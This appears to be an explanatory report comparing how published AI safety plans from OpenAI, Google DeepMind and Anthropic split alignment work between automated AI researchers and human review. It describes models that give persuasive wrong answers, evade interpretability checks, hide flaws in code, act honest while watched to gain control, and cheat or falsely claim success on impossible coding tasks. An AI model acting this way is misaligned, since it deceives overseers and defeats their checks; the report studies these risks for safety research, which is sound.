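# How published AI safety plans divide work between automated alignment research and human understanding

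## Two ways to use AI in alignment, and how to compare plans

AI alignment is research on getting AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. The companies that build the most capable systems, among them OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini), have published plans for keeping future systems aligned, as have outside researchers. The plans use AI both to carry out alignment research and to help people understand and judge what other AI systems have done. They differ in how much they rely on each use and in how long people would keep checking the work.

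Alignment concerns what a system aims at, not how competent it is or whether its user is moral. *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, notes that an aligned system could be too stupid to succeed at its task, and that another could run a phishing campaign while fully aligned with a scammer. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper on Google DeepMind's approach, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) count a system as misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and as mistaken when it does not know that harm will follow. One of their examples of misalignment is an AI giving a confident answer that it knows is wrong but that survives human scrutiny.

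Such answers are a problem for the usual way of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes outputs they would judge helpful more likely. This works as long as people give better outputs higher ratings. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how this becomes difficult with more capable systems, because people struggle to evaluate outputs that they do not fully understand. Once raters cannot tell a correct answer from a persuasive wrong one, the wrong answer earns the same reward, or a higher one if it is more persuasive.

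*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, extends the argument. Training removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are mostly ones they miss. More training against the same reviewers could make those errors even harder to find.

The danger is greatest in hard-to-check tasks, which have no objective test of success, so someone must judge the result by argument or taste. Tests can check code, but they can't show whether findings from today's models apply at all to the next one. Vague criteria alone do little harm. People reliably recognise a picture of a bus, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about tasks where the criteria are vague and human judgement is also systematically wrong. They find many such tasks in alignment research,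 because nobody can safely release a powerful system just to see whether it does serious harm. Researchers instead measure stand-ins, such as honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker models, and then have to decide what the results imply.

### Two uses that overlap

Automated alignment research is alignment research in which AI systems propose, run and interpret the work, while people set goals or review results to varying degrees. In 2023 OpenAI's Superalignment team set out to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". Speed is a large part of the motive. AI systems may come to do a growing share of the research that produces their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Shah and colleagues think a runaway version of this process is plausible, and accept that AI may then have to take on more of the safety work because people would have little calendar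 time to notice and react to new problems.

Scalable oversight, which Google DeepMind calls amplified oversight, uses AI to help an overseer judge work that is too hard to judge alone. It can serve human understanding, which here means that people grasp what an AI system did and why well enough to accept, reject or redirect its work. In debate, two copies of an AI argue before a human judge and criticise each other's reasoning. The judge may find it easier to rule on one disputed step than on a whole answer. A simpler method is a critique tool, a model that lists the flaws in an output. In iterated distillation and amplification, a person works with many copies of a trusted, moderately capable system, and developers train a stronger system to imitate that team. The cycle then repeats with the stronger system as the helper.

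Two further aids involve examining the model instead of its answer. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to explain its behaviour. Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts, to detect bad intent or error.

The two uses overlap because one tool can serve both. Suppose one model writes an analysis of an experiment and a second model criticises it. Reading the criticism can help a person judge the analysis. If the developer then uses that judgement as a reward, the same exchange also trains the model that will write the next analysis. Bowkis and colleagues describe these two roles for oversight methods. Developers can use them to train research agents on hard-to-check work, or to test whether agents trained on easier work have learned to do the harder kind. A reader therefore can't infer much about how much people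 will understand from a plan's use of debate or critique. A judge can pick the right side of a debate without understanding the whole argument well, and a person may never read a critique that serves only as an automatic reward.

Weak-to-strong generalization doesn't need a competent judge, because developers train a stronger model on a weaker supervisor's labels and hope it will outperform the supervisor. Researchers score the method by performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between the weak supervisor and a fully trained strong model that the method closes. If the supervisor scores 60%, the fully trained strong model 80%, and the strong model trained on weak labels 75%, the method has closed 15 of the 20 points, a PGR of 0.75. Calculating PGR requires the right answers, which researchers don't have for hard-to-check tasks.

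### A scale with three steps

Plans can be compared by how much of the work people still do or check. With assistance, a human researcher runs the study and AI does parts of it. With review, AI does the research and people check the results. At handoff, people stop checking the substance of AI-run safety work and rely on the AI's judgement.

In *Automation collapse*, Irving, Korbak and Hilton (2024) distinguish two ways to review an AI-written safety method: checking its test results, and checking the method and the reasoning behind it. They argue that checking test results gives less assurance than it seems to, because people first need good grounds to think that the tests would expose an unsafe system. People who have such grounds have in effect designed their own safety method and left AI to fill in the details, and the whole arrangement deserves the same scrutiny as any human-written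 method. Checking the AI's reasoning avoids this problem, but people must be able to follow the reasoning.

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, provides a finer scale. It rates tasks in AI research from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Ratings of 2 and 3, where a person directs the AI closely, correspond to assistance. A rating of 4 is close to review, since the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request and a person supervises and approves. A rating of 5 need not amount to handoff, because it records only who did the work, and a person can still rely on an independent test of code that an AI wrote alone. Anthropic applied the scale to its own AI research and development and put 26% of the work at level 4 in August 2026 and none at level 5, according to Mint's *AI's role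 in building AI surging?*. Those figures cover all such work, most of which has nothing to do with alignment.

Handoff may also happen gradually. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a series of AI generations, each helping people assess whether the next is safe. The assessment might take the form of a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. At first, people assemble the assessment from evidence that AI helped gather. Later, AI agents assemble it, and people review it much as a funding body reviews the output of a grant. Agents also produce far more research than people do, and reviewers under pressure to keep up will miss more. So a developer could still have human review in its written plan while being close to handoff in practice.

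### Five questions for every plan

Who chooses the problems? Who does the work? Who judges the results? What must people still understand? What resources does the developer or research group commit?

Choosing which problems to work on may matter more than doing the technical work. Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that AI is rapidly automating technical execution, and that the bottleneck is now turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which directions matter. He thought in March 2026 that AI was unlikely to replace human judgement in those tasks within 18 months. But the two kinds of work overlap. An AI that searches for bad behaviour in another model also decides which behaviours to look for, how to read an ambiguous transcript and what to report.

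Researchers disagree about who can judge the results. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that much alignment research looks like normal science, which humanity has a good record of evaluating. He is less confident about conceptual research, where people can do little except think about the argument, but he expects automated experimental work to help there too. Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful about the experiments, because even when a result is sound, someone still has to judge what it implies for a different, more capable system.

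Plans can differ in how much humans are meant to understand, from the details of each experiment to only the grounds for trusting the AI that ran it. A developer's staffing, computing power and deadlines show whether it is acting on its plan.

### One study at each step

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose that a developer has retrained a model on conversations in which the user states a false opinion and the good reply disagrees. The model now does well on fresh conversations of that kind. Does the fix hold when a user shows it a bad poem, or grows annoyed after an hour of argument? (The study and its numbers are invented.)

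With AI as an assistant, a researcher picks the new situations, writes down what counts as failure, and has a model generate 500 test conversations, run them and score the replies. She sees the prompts, the code, the chart and as many transcripts as she wants. She will probably catch a broken script, or a scorer that counts politeness as flattery. She may miss a small choice that she did not know she had delegated. For example, an AI agent might name a test file `scheming_test.py` and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Bowkis and colleagues give this as a mistake a human researcher would be unlikely to make. A revealing file name could spoil a sycophancy test in the same way. She may also miss her own mistakes, for instance if the model's response to bad poems turns out to be a poor guide to how it treats a bad business plan.

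Under review, she asks an AI system to find out whether the fix generalises and to improve it if it does not. The system chooses the situations, defines a sycophancy score, tries sixty variants of the fix and reports that the score fell from 30% to 2% across ten tests. She sees the report and a selection of transcripts, and can ask for more. She should notice if a conclusion contradicts its own chart, but she might miss a flaw in the score. If the score counts only open agreement with false statements, a model can do well by not mentioning faults that the user would rather not hear about. Because the system kept the best-scoring of sixty variants, a variant that exploits this flaw had a good chance of being chosen. Later studies that reuse the score will have the same flaw.

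The ten tests may also be weaker evidence than they look. Suppose each has a 20% chance of missing a remaining fault. If the misses are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2 to the tenth power, about one in ten million. But suppose every test has the user state an opinion outright, and this shared design has a 5% chance of hiding the fault from all ten. The chance that all ten miss it is then about 5%. Bowkis and colleagues see the same weakness in whole safety assessments, where many papers can rest on one unexamined assumption even if each is correct on its own terms.

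An AI that does alignment research may also have a version of the fault it is studying. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research, told Transformer that reinforcement learning rewards models for not pointing out problems in their own work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, and people still catch many such errors fairly easily, but they would find it harder to catch an overstated conclusion in a field where nobody knows the answer.

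After handoff, the researcher does not read the report. AI systems decide that sycophancy needs study, judge the fix adequate and enter that judgement in the next model's safety assessment. She sees perhaps one line of it. Every error described above can now go unnoticed, as can crude ones she would have caught in an afternoon's reading. Handoff makes sense only if the AI makes fewer serious mistakes than the people it replaces, and people need to establish that beforehand. In this example, some mistakes can still be corrected after release, because users notice flattery and the developer can retrain the model. But a system that hides dangerous aims may do harm before anyone can correct it.

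### What developers publish

Published papers give a rough baseline for what developers work on. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted each into the one topic that fit it best.

| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
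| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning dangerous abilities | 2 |
| Deliberately misaligned test models | 1 |
| Safety among multiple AI systems | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AI systems | 0 |

The top row includes debate, amplification and feedback from AI models, so methods for judging and explaining AI dominated the published work. Commercial use may partly explain this, because human feedback also makes products more helpful. Automated alignment research does not appear as a topic. The table is out of date. By 2025, Google DeepMind had made the control of possibly misaligned systems, a topic with no papers in the table, one of its two lines of defence.

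*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), a later and broader count that runs to March 2025, found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from five companies and 795 from six American universities. The companies increasingly focused on alignment and testing before release. A keyword search for sycophancy, persuasion, addictive features and reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in a training goal) found only 6 company papers and 16 academic ones, after adjustment for shared authorship. Because the two counts use such different definitions of safety, the increase from 80 to 383 is not evidence of a trend.

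Counts of this kind miss much of the research they are meant to measure. Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, checked the earlier data for his own field and reported, in a comment on Stein-Perlman's forum post *IAPS* (2024), that about half of his company's output was missing. Companies also keep some results to themselves. Strauss and colleagues saw signs that overall AI publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, possibly for competitive reasons, so a drop in papers need not mean a drop in research. A tally by topic also can't show how good the work was, whether AI did it, or how well people understood the result.

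Computing power is an alternative measure. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, proposes that developers disclose how they allocate it. Mint reported that during one week of July 2026, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development, and about 12% of the portion used for AI-driven research. Anthropic called these estimates conservative, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, and cautioned that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computation.

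## OpenAI's superalignment plan, 2022 to 2024

OpenAI published a plan for AI to do alignment research almost a year before it set up a team to carry it out. Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, then researchers at the company, described the plan in an August 2022 blog post, *Our approach to alignment research*. They knew of no alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, and they expected finding one to be very difficult. So they set the more modest goal of aligning a system just well enough that it could make faster and better progress on alignment than people can.

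### Three stages in 2022

The plan started from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI already used on its products. OpenAI had used this method to train InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3, to follow instructions. People preferred InstructGPT to a model 100 times its size that lacked this training. The extra training took about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. InstructGPT still failed some simple instructions and was not always truthful. Leike and his co-authors did not expect human feedback alone to align a system as capable as a person, because the method works only while people can judge the output accurately.

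In the next stage, AI would help people evaluate other AI systems, mainly through recursive reward modeling. Developers train an assistant to help people judge another system's work, use those judgements to train that system, and repeat the process on harder tasks with better assistants. OpenAI had already built simple assistants. One wrote chapter summaries that let people check a summary of a whole book without reading the book, and another wrote critiques that helped people find about 50% more flaws in a text.

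Finally, AI would do the alignment research. Human researchers would gradually shift from producing research to reviewing AI's research, until AI did almost all the intellectual work. This is the review step on the scale from assistance to handoff. OpenAI expected the necessary systems to be easier to align than general-purpose AI because they would need human-level ability in only a few fields and could work without unrestricted internet access. Language models also seemed suitable to OpenAI because they had learned a great deal about human values from text and, as first trained, did not pursue their own goals. The models of 2022 were not yet good enough to help much.

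OpenAI listed several weaknesses in its approach. It said it was investing too little in interpretability and robustness. An AI assistant with a subtle bias could pass it on to every judgement it helped people make. And the least capable model that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use unless it was aligned first. If so, OpenAI would get little help from its own systems.

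### The plan of July 2023

Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, announced the Superalignment team in *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023). The team would work on aligning superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, which they thought could arrive within the decade. They gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems, and OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had already secured. They would count the problem as solved only if their evidence and arguments convinced other researchers in machine learning and AI safety.

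Leike explained the plan in two long interviews that year, one with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (*24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*) and one with Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. He told Wiblin that he did not know how to align a superintelligence and that people alive today might never find out. But he said they only needed to align an automated researcher about as capable as the best human alignment researchers. That system would help to align a slightly more capable successor, which would do the same for the next one.

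Leike divided the work AI would take over into two types of task. The first was ordinary machine-learning work, such as coding an experiment, running it and reading the results, which he expected the rest of the industry to automate anyway. The second was deciding what to study, for instance which experiment would most improve scalable oversight. He wanted his team to concentrate on automating the second because alignment was still so poorly understood that experts disagreed about the most promising directions. The team hoped to know by mid-2025 which techniques would align the automated researcher, and to have mostly finished building the researcher by mid-2026. That would leave a year for it to work on aligning superintelligence.

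OpenAI set out three steps for aligning the automated researcher: develop a scalable training method, validate the resulting model, and stress-test the whole process.

To train a model to do alignment research, the team needed a way to reward good research even when people could not easily recognise it. It planned to use scalable oversight for this. The simplest example Leike gave Filan was a model that criticises code. People are bad at finding bugs but can usually confirm one that a critic points out, so a person with a critic can supervise harder work than a person alone. The team also studied how models generalize to tasks that nobody supervised. If a model trained on easy tasks with reliable answers went on to do hard tasks honestly, people would not have to judge every hard task.

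Leike said his team's job was to make models capable of machine-learning research trustworthy enough to use. It was not to build an excellent AI scientist, though Wiblin observed that many readers of the announcement thought so. Leike expected models with these research abilities to appear whatever OpenAI did. A power-seeking model could recommend safety techniques that looked good but gave it, or its successors, more control. It would behave exactly like an honest model while people were watching.

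The plan therefore used oversight mainly to train and check the automated researcher. Oversight would also teach people something about the research, but the plan did not require them to follow all of it. Leike told Filan that nobody could look at everything done by the equivalent of millions of researchers. He wanted people to stay in control even after they could no longer understand everything the AI did, and he wanted some of them to keep trying to understand at a high level what it was aiming for.

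The team would then validate the trained model by automating the search for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the model, which could be evidence that training had failed. Leike insisted on keeping these checks out of training. If developers train a model until an interpretability tool no longer finds signs of deception, the model may only have learned to evade that tool, in which case they can no longer use it to check for deception.

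In a first attempt at automated interpretability, OpenAI had used GPT-4, its best model at the time, to explain about 300,000 neurons (the basic computing units) in the much older GPT-2. GPT-4 also scored each explanation by how well it predicted when the neuron was active. The explanations were mostly poor. Leike said this was partly because a single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things. He valued the method because it could cover a whole model in detail, which no human team could do. He also told Filan that interpretability was neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment.

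Another check involved training two automated researchers by different methods, one using AI-assisted human judgements and the other using easy tasks, in the hope that it would generalize to harder ones. Each could then examine the other's answers, and people could investigate any disagreements. The check would be weaker if both models had inherited the same fault, which is quite possible if they were built on the same base model.

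Finally, the team would stress-test its checks by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the checks caught them. Leike compared this to hiring someone to break into an office and shake your hand, which tests the locks without anything being stolen. A test model might secretly try to run a harmless line of code or get a person to say a certain phrase. The researchers would not try to repair the model, but would measure how much help it needed to learn to lie consistently and pass every check. If it needed a lot, that would suggest ordinary training was unlikely to produce such a model by accident, though only for models of similar ability.

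### Is checking research easier than doing it?

The plan depends on people being able to judge, with AI help, alignment research that they could not have produced as quickly themselves. Leike (2022) gave his fullest argument for this in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* and repeated it in both interviews. He argued that checking is easier than producing in many fields. Most computer scientists believe that some mathematical problems have solutions that are easy to check but very hard to find. Football fans can see who is winning without being able to play at that level, and most people can pick a good smartphone but could not build one. Companies can usually tell whether an employee is doing well with much less effort than the job takes.

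Leike's evidence from research was an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. He estimated that a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write, while four three-hour reviews take 12 hours in total. The committees still agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper.

The 77% agreement rate is weaker support than it seems. If each committee accepted a quarter of papers at random, the two would agree about 62% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 plus 0.75 × 0.75), so 77% is better than chance but not by a wide margin. Two committees can also agree on a flawed result because they share a blind spot, and alignment reviewers have to worry about that kind of error.

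The figures also imply a limit on how much faster research could go. Leike wanted AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, so that the same staff could produce up to 1,000 times as much. But if a paper takes 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review, people who only review can handle about 83 times as many papers as they could have written. To go beyond that, they would have to review faster than conference reviewers do, leave more of the reviewing to AI, or leave some papers unread. Leike thought people could check a random sample, and he wanted every piece of work to have some chance of being in it. A sample can show how common ordinary mistakes are, but it is less useful for catching a rare, deliberate one.

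Leike gave counterexamples to his principle that checking work is easier than doing it. It is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a signature is genuine. Work designed to deceive is also harder to check than honest work. An AI could hide a weakness in training code by controlling the random numbers, and a reviewer who had never heard of the trick would miss it. Leike left open how much easier checking is when reviewers can't safely run the code, since rewriting it might then take less effort than finding the flaw. He thought his supporting examples strongly suggested that the principle holds for alignment research, but he did not claim they proved it.

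A critic replied in *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, that Leike might be right in general but that alignment research is difficult to evaluate at present, so AI assistants should not be its main source. Leike accepted that experts disagree about what good alignment research is, and told Filan that this was a sign of a hard problem and a young field with little experimental evidence. He also argued in his essay that if nobody could recognise a good solution, human researchers would be stuck too, since whoever found one could not convince anyone else to use it. This is a fair point about alignment research in general, but it is a weaker argument for automating that research, because human researchers rarely try to deceive their reviewers and produce far fewer papers than AI systems would.

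Filan pressed Leike on research that only looks good. A critic trained on human approval might learn to write criticism that merely sounds convincing. People using it would then get better at spotting things that sound wrong, but not at finding actual errors. Each round of training could strengthen the illusion. Leike called this an important and valid concern and proposed to measure it.

Leike's preferred experiment was to plant a flaw in a piece of work, show people either the good or the flawed version, and see how often they noticed the flaw with and without AI help. Because the researchers planted the flaw, they know which version is worse even if the task is too hard for any expert to grade. A related test measures the gap between the flaws a model can detect and the flaws it reports. Researchers train one copy of the model to tell flawed work from good work and have another copy write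 critiques. If the first copy recognises 90% of the flawed samples but the critiques mention the flaw in only 60% (invented figures), reviewers are not being told about some flaws that the model can detect. In his 2022 essay, Leike reported that this gap was surprisingly small but did not shrink in larger models.

Both tests measure only how well people and critics find flaws that someone thought to plant or that the model can recognise. When Filan asked whether the first copy might have learned only what looks wrong to people, Leike conceded that he should not have called the planted flaws "ground truth". He still thought people could become very confident that a flaw was real by checking the reason given for it. Such checking works for a bug in a program but less well for an argument about how the next model will behave, where Bowkis and colleagues later expected the most serious undetected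 errors.

### Is a useful researcher already dangerous?

OpenAI had itself raised the other main objection in 2022. An automated alignment researcher has to be creative, able to plan, and very good at thinking about how AI systems go wrong. Filan asked whether such a system would have anything left to solve if people had already made it safe. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing AI safety group, made the stronger claim that good alignment research requires a general ability to find ways of reaching goals, and that this ability also makes an AI dangerous.

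Leike thought that a much weaker system could be useful. It could do small, self-contained tasks, such as reading a paper and suggesting the next experiment, and people or simple programs could combine the results. No single task would require the system to pursue a goal over months. His example was a model that writes mathematical proofs, which an ordinary program can check line by line. Filan answered that even choosing the next experiment well requires keeping the whole research goal in mind. Leike agreed, but said that developers could put the goal in the model's instructions and still reward each suggestion on its merits, rather than train the model on the outcome of a four-year project.

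He was willing to accept lower performance for this. A chatbot made less capable by safety training may lose customers to a rival, but an automated researcher only has to be useful to the people who run it. This reasoning holds as long as OpenAI is not racing to automate the rest of its research. If competitors use faster, less restricted systems to build better models, slow alignment research could fall behind.

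Leike treated the order in which useful and dangerous abilities appear as an empirical question. He proposed measuring how well models can deceive people or copy themselves out of the company's computers, and comparing that with how much they help in alignment research. If they become useful well before they become dangerous, the plan has time to work. Leike expected the useful abilities to come first, but he had little direct evidence because GPT-4 had been too weak to help his team much. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?*, an essay prompted by Filan's interview, identifies the same two points of disagreement: how capable a system must be to solve alignment, and how hard it is to align one for that purpose.

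A related worry was that any system able to automate alignment research could also automate the rest of AI research and bring more dangerous models sooner. Leike replied that other people would automate AI research anyway. He thought automation would help alignment more than other AI research, since alignment had so few researchers and new models would still take months to train. He also argued that once AI did the research, a company could move computer chips from making models more capable to making them safer whenever alignment fell behind. He wrote that asking for more resources would be much easier than asking colleagues to stop work they were excited about.

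He put the chance that some version of the plan would eventually align superintelligence at 85%, up from about 60% a year earlier. Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market that gave the project a 15% chance of succeeding within four years. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi) welcomed the commitment of people and computing power but remained deeply sceptical of the plan because he did not see how it would make the hard parts of the problem easier.

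### Weak supervisors and strong students

The team's best-known result came from its work on generalization. Leike had been wary of relying on generalization, and wrote in 2022 that developers who trusted a model to behave well on work they no longer evaluated would be "flying blind". By the time he spoke to Filan, he had become more interested, partly because Sutskever kept raising the question, and he thought experiments might show when such trust was justified.

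Collin Burns and colleagues published the experiments in December 2023 as *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. No superhuman AI existed for people to supervise, so they used a small model in place of the people and a large one in place of the AI. In the most extreme case, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported, a model on a par with GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, supervised GPT-4. The researchers trained the small supervisor on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained the large model, the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct answers and used its score as the ceiling for what the student could achieve.

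They scored each experiment by performance gap recovered, which has this formula:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor's score)

A student model with a high PGR can still make many errors. If the supervisor scores 65%, the student 85%, and a model trained on correct answers 90%, the PGR is 20 ÷ 25, or 0.8, but the student makes 50% more mistakes than the model trained on correct answers (15% against 10%).

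Burns and colleagues tried three types of task. On 22 standard language tests, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, students regularly beat their supervisors. With ordinary training, GPT-4 closed only about a quarter of the gap between its GPT-2-level supervisor and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. It closed nearly 80% when the researchers changed the training to reward it for keeping its own confident answers where they conflicted with the supervisor's labels. That put it close to the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT.

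On chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move, students of the weakest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap, while students only a little stronger than their supervisors could recover more than 40%. On the third task, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, students typically recovered about 10% of the gap and seldom more than 20%.

This last task is the closest to real alignment training, because developers use such predictions to reward their models. It also had the weakest results. The researchers concluded that human feedback might work poorly on superhuman models without further advances. None of their improvements worked across all three tasks.

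"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also describes two ways in which its experiment may be easier than the real problem. A future model might copy human mistakes more readily than GPT-4 copied a small model's, since it will have learned from enormous amounts of human writing and may be very good at predicting what a person would say. GPT-4 had also probably read many examples of people doing similar tasks correctly, so poor labels may have been enough to bring out an ability it already had. A future model would have no such examples of superhuman work to learn from, because nobody has written any.

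The experiment also provided little evidence about deception, because the students had no reason to hide anything. A high PGR shows that a model can outperform its teacher, but not that it would be honest with a teacher it wanted to mislead. PGR still became a convenient score for later work, including Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, which used it to grade training methods found by AI agents.

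### The 20% pledge and the end of the team

OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike told Wiblin that the secured compute included everything the company could already use and everything it had ordered. He told Filan he thought the 20% might exceed all other investment in alignment combined. It was meant for the alignment problem as a whole, so other teams could use some of it. Leike was confident that OpenAI would provide more if his team had a good plan for using it.

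OpenAI promised a share of a fixed amount of computing power. Wiblin told Leike that some people had noticed this share might become a small part of the total as OpenAI bought more chips. If the company's computing power had doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would have equalled 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three. Leike answered that the right comparison was with earlier spending on alignment, which the pledge far exceeded.

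Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for the business magazine Fortune, that the team never received anything close to that amount. Half a dozen people who knew the team's work told him that it had a much smaller share of the regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews. One source said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. The same source said that the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

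Kahn's sources were anonymous and knew mainly what the team itself had received, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Leike had described the pledge as covering the whole problem, so OpenAI might have counted other teams' work towards it, but no published figures show that it did. Either way, the team that was supposed to turn computing power into alignment research could not get the computing power it asked for. Leike had argued that a company could shift chips to alignment when needed, which assumed that its executives would agree.

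Most of the sources said the shortage of computing power worsened after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman and rehired him within days after the staff rebelled. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, said publicly that he "deeply regretted" his part in it, left the board and never returned to work at the company. The sources told Kahn that Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. One source said instead that the shortage had existed from the start.

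Sutskever formally left OpenAI in May 2024, and Leike resigned a few days later. In posts on X, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The year before, he had described to Filan a similar conflict, in which safety researchers still have doubts about a system while every week of delay costs the company money. He had proposed getting much better at measuring alignment, so that fewer decisions about delay would depend on a disagreement between experts.

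Less than a year into the four-year programme, OpenAI disbanded the superalignment team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model. They put more emphasis on rigorous testing of the models OpenAI was developing, and less on theoretical ways to align much more powerful ones.

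## OpenAI's automated AI researcher, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* came out in March 2025, ten months after the company disbanded its superalignment team. It contained no plan to build an automated alignment researcher. OpenAI had once expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, to arrive suddenly, and thought developers could only rehearse for it. It now expected a series of steadily more useful systems, and thought the best way to make the next one safe was to release the current one and learn from it.

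OpenAI kept a looser version of the idea behind its 2023 plan. It wanted safety methods that work better as models become more capable, and it believed that "increased intelligence can be harnessed to align superintelligence", though it called this "not yet proven". Its examples were modest: AI-written critiques had helped people notice flaws, GPT-4 was helping with content rules and moderation, and OpenAI had used its o1 model's reasoning abilities to improve that model's own alignment.

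OpenAI also proposed interfaces through which people could check, guide and audit AI systems, and AI systems that notice unclear risks and ask a supervisor about them. It said people had to be able to step in even if a system could copy itself or change its objectives. But it did not specify which parts of alignment research people would keep. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, doubted that promises of human control would last. He expected competition to push people out of any process as soon as they stopped contributing to it.

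### From an alignment researcher to an AI researcher

In October 2025, Sam Altman gave OpenAI until September 2026 to build an AI assistant that could do research at the level of an intern, and until March 2028 to build a more capable researcher, as Jungco (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*.

Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, gave more detail in an interview the following March, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. The intern would handle tasks that take a person a few days. The 2028 system would consist of many agents working on hard problems in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry, and even economics and politics. Pachocki imagined "a whole research lab in a data center", with people in charge and setting the goals. At the time he let AI code experiments that had once taken him a week, but would not let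 it design a complex system by itself.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes the company's aim as an automated researcher that works under human supervision on both deep learning and alignment. It adds that such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". The system could plausibly have the skills for this, since much alignment research consists of machine-learning experiments. But the claim does not specify how much alignment work the system would do, and OpenAI gave no figure for alignment's share of its agents' work.

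The change also weakens Leike's argument that an automated alignment researcher did not need to perform as well as a commercial model. OpenAI now wants its automated researcher to keep the company ahead of competitors. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. A system built for that purpose speeds up work on making models more capable as well as work on making them safe, so safety depends on how the company divides the system's time between the two.

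There is some evidence that alignment still gets some of that time. Pachocki writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics but is prioritizing recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research because they are more urgent. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reports that staff time spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. The increase came from both new hires and transfers. The figure counts people's working weeks, so it doesn't show whether alignment researchers now get the computing power that the superalignment team lacked.

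### The research intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had met the first target. It used "intern" to mean a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set the target, defined success and measured the result, using its own records of how staff used coding agents.

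Its most widely reported figure was that by mid-August the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so agents ran for 24.8 hours for every eight hours of human work. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of research output. But the figure measures running time, not productivity, as Jungco points out, so a day an agent spends on a dead end counts as much as a day that produces a finding.

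OpenAI also reported that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. The number had risen along with use of Codex, its coding agent, but the company acknowledged that its computing power had grown too.

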